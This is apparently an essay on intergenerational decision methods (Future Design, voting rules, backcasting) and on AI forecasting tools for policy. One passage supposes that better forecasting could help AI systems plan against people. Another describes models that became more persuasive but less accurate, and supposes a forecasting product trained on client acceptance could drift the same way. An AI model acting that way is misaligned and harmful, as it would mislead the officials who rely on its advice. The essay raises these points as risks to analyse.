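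Researchers have since tried the game elsewhere. *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and the degree of capitalism* (2017) describes an experiment in Bangladesh, where rural groups chose the sustainable option more often than urban ones, mostly because more of their members were prosocial. In a later version, players first imagined belonging to the next group and said what they would want the present group to do, then chose from their own position. This procedure made them more likely to consider later groups. Discussion alone may not be enough, since many urban players in Nepal changed their minds while deliberating, but not in a way that helped later groups.

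Simpler reminders can also have an effect. In two experiments with 1,167 and 1,093 people, *When money is not enough* (2026) found that sustainable choices became more likely when people knew their decisions affected a future generation. Anthropocene's *Climate scientists experiment with connecting people in the present* (2024) reports a study in which thinking about future generations made people more willing to make sacrifices for them, though the effect did not appear in men.

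### Yahaba's plan from 2060

Yahaba, a commuter town of about 27,000 people in northern Japan, was the first municipality to use the method in policy decisions, according to RIETI's *Significance of emerging practices adopting “Imaginary Future Generations” (Ministry of the Future)*. In 2017, 26 residents discussed public housing and other public buildings in three sessions. They spoke as themselves, then as people living in 2050, and finally from whichever standpoint they preferred. While speaking as people of 2050, they wore traditional festival jackets to remind them of their role.

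Questionnaires showed that participants' perspectives had shifted. But every group took the standpoints in the same order, so some of the change could have come from seven weeks of learning about the subject. Only 20 of the 26 residents answered the last questionnaire. The participants were also probably more interested in the town's future than most residents, because the organisers invited 1,000 people at random and took the first 26 who accepted.

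Two years later, Yahaba used Future Design for its main town plan. Takahashi, Nakagawa and Saijo (2024) describe the process in *Toward a responsible exit from the research field*. Masaaki Takahashi, an official who helped run it, worried that a few residents who didn't represent the town would set goals 40 years ahead. Different residents might have imagined a different future, and it was unclear who would be responsible if the future the participants described never came.

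Six groups of residents imagined living in Yahaba in 2060, at their present age, and made 110 recommendations to the people of 2019. One participant was sceptical when she first heard the instructions, according to Hardy, in *What Happens When a Town Governs From the Future?*

Takahashi's solution was to give each group 20 votes for the recommendations that would do most to bring about its own vision, rather than have the town choose between the six visions. This resembled a test of robustness, because a recommendation with support from many groups was useful for reaching several futures. An official committee and its staff removed 55 recommendations as impractical or too specific, and the other 55 went into the plan with their rankings.

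The town council approved the plan in February 2020. Takahashi credits the plan with projects such as tree planting, the upkeep of mountain trails and the revival of a hot spring resort, though the town might have done these things anyway. Takahashi, Saijo and another researcher who advised the town wrote the account, so it comes from people with an interest in the method's success.

In a larger survey in the city of Suita, researchers sent questionnaires to 2,000 randomly selected households. Osaka University's *Adopting the perspective of Imaginary Future Generations (IFGs)* (2025) reports that people's views on raising water rates shifted significantly toward accepting an increase when they answered as members of a future generation. But people who imagine inheriting the water pipes don't have to imagine paying today's higher bill, so the result would be more convincing if the same people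 later voted for the increase.

### A vote that protects later players

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues tried changing the rules instead. In their game, five people share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for the next group; otherwise, all later groups get nothing.

When people decided individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10. But of the 18 pools that passed to a second group, only four were still full, and no full pool reached a fourth group. In another version, everyone proposed an amount and all five received the median proposal, the middle one when ranked by size. All 20 pools in that version survived until their games ended.

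A simplified calculation shows why the median rule is so effective. Suppose cooperative people take 10 units and everyone else takes 20. Without a vote, the pool survives only if all five people cooperate. If each has a 68% chance of cooperating, the chance of that is 0.68⁵, or about 15%. With the median rule, three cooperators are enough, and the chance that the pool survives rises to about 81%. In the experiment, the share of cooperators also rose to 88% under voting, which would bring the chance to about 99%.

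A post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, raises the question of whether the rule made more people feel responsible for the future or only gave confidence to those who already did. Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) partly answered this in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*. Their 415 online participants played a similar game in which the pool refilled if the group took no more than 40 units. Some knew this limit, while others knew only that it was between 30 and 50.

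Balmford and colleagues also recalculated the results for people who had acted individually, treating their decisions as votes. The table shows how often the pool refilled in these simulations.

| Rule | Known limit | Uncertain limit |
|---|---|---|
| People decide individually | 19% | 8% |
| The same decisions, counted as votes | 33% | 56% |
| People know they are voting | 90% | 78% |

When people knew the limit, counting their decisions as votes accounted for only 14 of the 71 percentage points that voting added. The rest came from people choosing smaller amounts because they knew they were voting. When the limit was uncertain, counting decisions as votes accounted for 48 of 70 points. People may have cared about later groups all along but been unwilling to hold back while others took more, so these results don't prove that voters cared more.

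The uncertain limit is a useful addition because nobody knows how much caution is enough for AI either. But these players knew the range in which the limit lay and exactly what would happen if they crossed it, so they were much less uncertain than people facing deep uncertainty.

### Better rules or better intentions?

The voting rule saved every pool in its first test, while Future Design raised sustainable choices only to 60%. These results don't show that changing the rules works better, because the two games had different problems. In Hauser and colleagues' game, most people already wanted to protect the pool and a minority ruined it. In the Japanese game, groups already decided together, and 72% of people in the groups without a representative preferred the larger sum, so a vote would usually have confirmed the selfish choice.

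So a voting rule helps when most people care about the future but can't otherwise restrain the rest. If most people don't care, their minds have to change before the rule can help.

The rule also has to bind everyone. Hauser and colleagues tried a version in which three people voted and the other two took whatever they liked. In simulations based on the players' decisions, 1.5% of pools lasted 15 generations, compared with 84% when the vote bound everyone. A safety agreement among three of five leading AI companies could fail in the same way. Asking executives to imagine life in 2060 wouldn't remove their incentive to keep up with competitors, though it might make some of them more willing to accept a rule that binds everyone.

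In *Binding the future boosts intergenerational sustainability*, Halali and Perez (2025) let players commit later generations to continue cooperating. Players widely supported this, even though it had a cost. A similar commitment could stop a new government from abandoning an AI agreement. But it would also make mistakes harder to correct, which is a serious drawback when the agreement's writers know so little about the AI it will have to cover.

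### Writing the history of 2045

In backcasting, people start from a desired future and work backwards to the steps that could lead there. They have to explain how things turned out well, whereas the representatives in Future Design have to defend the interests of later people.

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop that RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington in June 2024. The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. They split into two groups, and each group received a hopeful scenario set in 2045.

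In Rising Choir, an AI tool collects the opinions of billions of people so that they can make decisions by direct democracy. Robots do more than 95% of daily tasks, and the world economy has grown twentyfold, which would take growth of about 15% a year from 2024. In The Singularis, people enhanced with AI live in harmony with unenhanced people, and everyone works ten hours a week.

Each group imagined it had written a bestseller in 2045 about how AI had, to everyone's surprise, allowed humanity to flourish. It had to say what happened between 2025 and 2030, how later events unfolded, and what surprises helped or got in the way. After an hour, a technology journalist interviewed someone from each group as if they were the book's author.

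Over lunch, the Long Run Institute's staff presented three historical case studies. They covered machines that replaced workers, the booms and crashes that came with technologies such as electricity, and the monopolies of the late 19th and early 20th centuries. The groups then revised their stories, and everyone discussed what governments should do now.

Starting from the end makes the task more manageable because participants only have to find a few paths that reach the chosen ending. If there were just one yes-or-no turning point a year, there would be about two million possible paths from 2024 to 2045.

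The Singularis group found a fairly plausible path. Patients ask for AI enhancements to treat chronic illnesses or disabilities, regulators approve them, and the treatments gradually give people abilities that nobody has today. This path suggests that regulators may have to decide where treatment ends and enhancement begins.

The Rising Choir group spent much of the morning disputing its scenario. In the afternoon, both groups discussed institutions and policy more broadly, and the organisers believe the case studies helped. But the participants had already had a morning to raise their objections, so the discussion might have broadened anyway. They had also just heard a presentation about monopolies, so it is unsurprising that they warned AI could lead to them.

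Lempert and colleagues describe the workshop as a pilot and say they did not formally evaluate the effect of the history. They suggest surveying participants before and after future workshops, and giving the case studies to some groups but not others. They would also like participants to write their own scenarios, even if that takes a second day, and they want more detailed scenarios and a wider range of people. Most of the 12 participants in the pilot already had some connection to RAND or the Long Run Institute.

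The organisers deliberately left out catastrophic risks, so participants could identify steps towards a good 2045 but didn't examine whether those steps would prevent a disaster on the way.

### What can an imagined person know?

Someone who pretends to live in 2060 knows no more about 2060 than anyone else. This hardly matters in the yen game, where everyone knows what later groups want and what Option A will cost them. Residents of Yahaba can also safely assume that their successors will want clean water.

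Speaking for future people is much harder when the subject is AI. One participant might imagine a woman who is grateful that governments slowed AI down in 2027, while another might imagine a man whose daughter died of a disease that faster progress would have cured. Both participants could be sincere, and nothing in the exercise would show which view better represents the people of 2060. Participants may also present their own opinions as the wishes of people who can't object.

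Organisers can influence the answers too. *The Influence of Future Temporal Distance on Decision-Making in Futurability Education* found that participants preferred different policies depending on when the people they imagined lived. In the Suita survey, the description of the future society also affected the answers.

A Future Design exercise on AI could place some representatives in GO-Science's Slow Burn scenario, in which progress stalls, and others in Take-Off, in which AI surpasses experts. They could then vote on recommendations, as the groups in Yahaba did. They might disagree about how fast to develop AI but agree that today's governments should keep the ability to switch it off. The vote would show which aims they share, but testing whether a policy would achieve those aims would require other methods.

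### After the session ends

Most of the evidence that the effects last is anecdotal. *Praxis of Future Design*, a practitioners' manual from the Canon Institute for Global Studies, describes residents of the Japanese city of Uji who formed a group after their workshops and were still active six years later. Yahaba set up a future strategy division and decided to use the method for its next plan without outside researchers.

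Organisers are more likely to hear about groups like these than about ones that stopped meeting. Farmers and others in Finnish agriculture took part in two workshops on the future, but surveys before and after found no statistically significant change in their "futures consciousness", a measure of how people think about and engage with the future.

A town can also keep holding workshops without making different decisions. Researchers could test for an effect on decisions by randomly assigning some public committees to include a representative of 2050 for a year. They could compare how much each committee spends on safeguards with distant benefits, both during that year and after the representatives have left.

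## AI systems as aids to human forecasting and planning

AI systems now forecast about as accurately as superforecasters on questions that resolve within months, and they take minutes instead of weeks. A government that wants better forecasts could buy them instead of training its officials to forecast. But it would still need people who can judge which forecasts to trust and decide how to act on them, and people may get worse at both if they rely on AI to do them.

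### A flawed assistant that still helped

Early experiments treated AI as an assistant to human forecasters. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes one from November 2023, in which 991 people forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead. These included the dollar's value in roubles and the number of migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean.

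The researchers randomly gave each person one of three chatbots. One ran on GPT-4 Turbo, then among the best models, and was told to reason like a superforecaster. Another ran on the same model but was told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group got a much weaker chatbot that was told not to make forecasts. Everyone had to send at least one message but could ignore the advice.

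People with the good assistant had 24% less error than the control group, and people with the flawed one had 28% less. The difference between these two groups was not statistically significant, although the assistants' own forecasts differed a lot. When the researchers asked the assistants for forecasts directly, the good one's figure for migrants was 20% too high and the flawed one's was 471% too high.

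Part of this comes from a single question about the Bitcoin network's computing power, which many participants seem to have confused with the price of a bitcoin. Their answers were far too low, so an assistant that encouraged very high numbers helped them. Without that question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the flawed one by 29%. The researchers chose to run this analysis only after seeing the data, so these figures are less reliable.

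Even people given bad advice did better than the control group. Talking about numbers may have made them think harder, or a poor estimate may have stopped them from guessing wildly about unfamiliar quantities. The experiment can't show that either assistant was better than no chatbot, because the control group had a chatbot too.

Schoenegger and colleagues warn that the benefit of combining people and AI might not last. They note that in chess, a human could improve a computer's play between about 1994 and 2004, but after that computers were much stronger.

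### AI against superforecasters in 2026

The ForecastBench benchmark has two kinds of question. Dataset questions are about how a series such as a share price or an economic statistic will change. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and are often about one-off events. In April 2026, superforecasters still led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

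That lead was gone by July. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, and that Cassi's system ranked slightly above them on market questions. This was sooner than the institute's projections, which had ranged from late 2026 to spring 2027. In October, the economist Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gave the scores as 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI and 62.8 for ordinary people. Always answering 50% would score 50 and perfect foresight would score 100, so the best human and AI forecasters are still closer to guessing than to perfect foresight.

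Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single round in 2024. The AI systems answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for how hard each set was. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment gets less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for the autumn.

Another problem is that forecasters can see the current market price when they answer the market questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found none that had demonstrably beaten the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A high score on these questions may therefore show mainly that a forecaster knows when not to deviate from the market price.

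Live tournaments avoid the first problem because people and AI answer the same questions at the same time. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the AI team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero would be a tie.

| Season | AI team's score |
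|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. The best individuals still had an edge, since professionals took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone separately. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that an AI system was in first place in another Metaculus competition, the Summer Cup, on 20 August. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

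It isn't clear how much more AI forecasting can improve. Kapoor and Narayanan have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. The blogger Scott Alexander discusses their prediction in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He disagrees with them in general but has found no decisive argument against this prediction. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, AI forecasting scores should level off over the next year or two.

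### How an AI system produces a forecast

Most of the leading systems use a program to guide one or more language models through the research. If someone asked whether a legislature would pass an AI safety bill by June, Cassi's system would first generate search queries and smaller questions, such as whether a committee has scheduled a vote, and then filter out old or irrelevant pages.

The next task is to find a base rate, for example how often bills that reach this stage become law. AI has a large advantage here. De Neufville says a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For a question about an election in Ethiopia, one system read official results published in Amharic.

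Several models, or several runs of one model, then make separate estimates. If the estimates are 15%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 50%, the median is 30%. Another model can compare the reasoning behind them, and this might show that the highest estimate relied on a vote that has since been cancelled. Combining more estimates doesn't always help. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.1 against the professionals, much worse than the team of the best ten.

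Finally, the system may correct for a habit of being too sure or not sure enough. One common method is to raise the odds to a power a, chosen from the system's past results:

new odds = (old odds)^a.

A forecast of 30% has odds of 0.43 to 1. If the system usually stays too close to 50%, the exponent a might be 1.5, which lowers the forecast to about 22%. If it is usually overconfident, a might be 0.7, which raises the forecast to about 36%. Both faults occur. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a study in which leading models were consistently overconfident on 300 prediction-market questions. Flahavan reports in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* that the hedge fund Bridgewater designed its system to correct for hedging towards 50%.

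Alexander asked one of these systems whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8. The system estimated a 7% chance and cited 212 sources. A second company's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10%.

### From months to decades

The agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't show that any of the three is right about 2040. The final correction is a particular problem because it depends on a record of resolved questions, and no AI system has a record of forecasts made 15 years ahead.

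Researchers can't easily use old questions to test a model's long-range forecasting. A model trained today has already read that North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, so a good score on the questions Tetlock asked in 1997 would be weak evidence that it can forecast. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve this, according to research described in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* Even short-range tests have this problem. Bridgewater's system scored 0.108 against 0.111 for superforecasters (lower is better), but the questions had already resolved when it was tested, and *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that a few of the system's search results may have revealed the answers.

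Long-range forecasts also depend on how fast AI itself improves. The system Alexander used predicted that halving colds would be extremely hard "without transformative AI acceleration". Suppose the chance is 5% without such an acceleration and 30% with it. The overall forecast is then 7.5% if the acceleration has a 10% chance of happening, and 20% if it has a 60% chance. AI forecasters seem to underestimate AI progress, as people tend to do. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, but AI solved one in September.

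Policymakers usually need answers to conditional questions, such as what would happen if they adopted a policy. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute told Alexander that AI was probably still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

A correct conditional forecast can still mislead people about the effects of a decision. For example, governments might sign an AI treaty because a serious accident has just happened. The treaty would then be a sign of danger even if it made the world safer. The institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations, to test whether AI can distinguish causation from correlation. Unlike with a real treaty, researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it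 makes.

### The case for building tools early

Qureshi describes two broad groups of AI decision tools, which include forecasting systems. Some tools, such as automated fact-checkers, help people work out what is true or likely. Others help people cooperate, for instance by searching for deals that both sides would accept or checking whether each side is keeping its promises. Having a verification tool a few months earlier might allow countries to agree on safety rules before dangerous systems exist.

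New technology often takes a long time to reach the people who need it. Qureshi points out that the basic technology behind mRNA vaccines had been proven by the mid-2000s, but the COVID-19 vaccines arrived only in late 2020. The AI Futures Project devotes a supplement in AI 2040's *Plan A* to AI tools for forecasting and planning, though it classifies the supplement as speculative analysis.

Qureshi acknowledges the objection that companies might build the tools anyway, and it looks stronger now than when the article appeared in September 2025. Start-ups have since brought AI forecasting close to the level of the best human forecasters, partly because it can make money. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. But there is little money in forecasting whether a safety law will work, so charities and governments may still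 need to pay for tools for such questions.

Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its paper *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that automated research will let anyone with enough computing power build good tools quickly. If so, early work on the software could soon be obsolete, and preparing institutions to use the tools would be more useful. Another Forethought paper, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, recommends showing AI companies and governments what good AI advice can do, before they face their largest decisions. It also warns that people may oppose a method if they first hear of it when it contradicts them.

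The tools could also do harm. Better forecasting might improve AI systems' planning, including planning against people, and a government could use a superior negotiating tool to gain power over others. Qureshi thinks the tools should help more often than they hurt, because most bad decisions come from mistakes rather than malice. That seems right for fact-checkers but is less convincing for strategic forecasting, which people want in large part because it could give them a lead over rivals.

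### Shared errors and interested suppliers

When many people use the same assistant, their individual forecasts may improve while their combined forecast gets worse, as happened in the 2023 experiment. With the Bitcoin question left out, people who had the flawed assistant had an average error of 0.47, compared with 0.67 in the control group. But the error of each group's median forecast was 0.28 with the flawed assistant and 0.15 in the control group.

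The control group's errors went in different directions, so many cancelled out. The flawed assistant's forecasts were too high on all six questions, which probably made its users' forecasts too high as well. The good assistant didn't cause this problem, and including the Bitcoin question reverses the result, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Still, a finance ministry, a central bank and an insurer that all consult the same model may mistake one opinion for three. The two AI forecasts about colds may also have relied on similar models and the same web pages.

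Harford is uneasy that some of the world's most powerful companies control the systems that make these forecasts. Google DeepMind and xAI both have forecasting systems near the top of ForecastBench, and both develop the models that governments are trying to regulate. An official who asks a forecasting system whether a licensing law would reduce the risk from AI could be using a product of a company that opposes the law. A good public track record offers limited protection, because a system could give unbiased forecasts about elections and share prices, which outsiders can check, and slanted ones on questions that won't resolve for decades. Using systems from several companies would help, unless the companies have the same interest in the answer.

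AI can also be persuasive without being right. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The changes to training and instructions that made the models considerably more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A forecasting product trained on whether clients accept its advice could likewise become more persuasive but less accurate.

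### What happens to unused skills

There don't seem to be any long-term trials of whether AI makes people worse at forecasting, but researchers have studied its effect on other skills. In "Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning" (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group during practice, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the harm to exam scores.

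Experienced professionals may lose skills too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies in four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

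Some skills fade faster than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a simulator with less and less automation. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and noticing failed instruments. Similarly, an official who relies on AI might still know how to calculate a Brier score but no longer notice when a forecast has left something out.

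Reliance on AI doesn't always weaken judgement. In the experiment with images of blood cells, people who practised with an AI system's cautious probabilities were better calibrated when they later worked without it. The effect on judgement seems to depend a great deal on how people use the tool.

Human forecasts can also be useful when they are less accurate than an AI system's, if the two make different errors. Suppose the AI's typical error is 10 percentage points and a trained official's is 15, and neither forecasts consistently too high or too low. A weighted average of the two can beat the AI alone if the correlation between their errors is below 10/15, or about 0.67. At a correlation of 0.3, the best average gives the official a weight of 23% and reduces the typical error to about 9.3 points.

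That gain is small, and it disappears if the official looks at the AI's forecast first and adjusts it slightly, because the two forecasts then have nearly the same errors. Officials should therefore write down their own forecasts before they see the AI's. This would also keep them in practice and give their employer a record of when people or AI did better.

Another reason to keep people involved, according to Harford, is that the work of forecasting can be more valuable than the number it produces. He cites research by Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to make people less politically polarised. A minister who only reads an AI's forecast would miss that benefit.

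### Using AI to plan

Planners often need forecasts for many alternatives. De Neufville points out that asking superforecasters about dozens of them usually costs too much and takes too long, but that AI could make forecasting that many practical. At $8 a forecast, an agency could update its forecasts for 100 signposts every week for about $42,000 a year.

AI can also help with the early stages of planning under deep uncertainty. Building the computer model for Robust Decision Making usually requires long discussions in which analysts turn people's informal descriptions into equations. In a paper on environmental planning, Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) propose having a language model write the first draft of this model. It picks out the goals, possible actions and uncertainties from a plain-language description, suggests how different groups might see the problem, combines these views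 into one model and writes the code. People check and correct the results at every step.

Pei and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant on two invented cases and got acceptable models after a few rounds of correction. One was a standard exercise about how much pollution to release into a lake. Its code is public, so the language model may have seen the answer in training. The other was about how a wind-power company should bid in an electricity market. It was a better test because earlier researchers had modelled it in different ways.

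This could make models of AI policy much easier to build, including the several rival models that Lempert recommends, but people would still have to check whether the equations are true. Opponents of a policy should help check them, since a single language model might leave the same thing out of every draft.

### Aims, acceptable risks and trust

Suppose a perfectly accurate AI system predicts that one safety law would leave a 2% chance of catastrophe and delay new medicines by a year, while a stricter law would leave a 1% chance and delay them by five years. Even with these predictions, which law is better depends on how much delay people will accept for a given reduction in risk, and on who would suffer from the delay. AI could explain the consequences to voters or summarise what voters want, but elected officials would still have to choose and answer for the result.

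People also have to decide when to trust an AI forecast, which is hard to do fairly once they have seen it. Alexander asked two AI systems about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with technical checks on data centres. Their estimates of 1% and 2.2% were unwelcome, because his movement was putting a lot of money and effort into such a treaty. He decided that the question was probably not one that AI forecasters can answer reliably, and admitted that he had rejected their advice the first time it seriously conflicted with his views.

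He may well be right, since the treaty would be unprecedented and AI forecasters have a poor record on questions about AI. But anyone can find a reason to dismiss a particular forecast. An agency could guard against this by using AI's results on similar questions to decide beforehand which kinds of question it will trust AI on. It might act on AI forecasts of next year's chip exports, for instance, but treat a forecast of a treaty in the 2030s as one opinion among several. Officials who have had their own forecasts scored should be better at making this decision, because they know how convincing a wrong forecast can seem.
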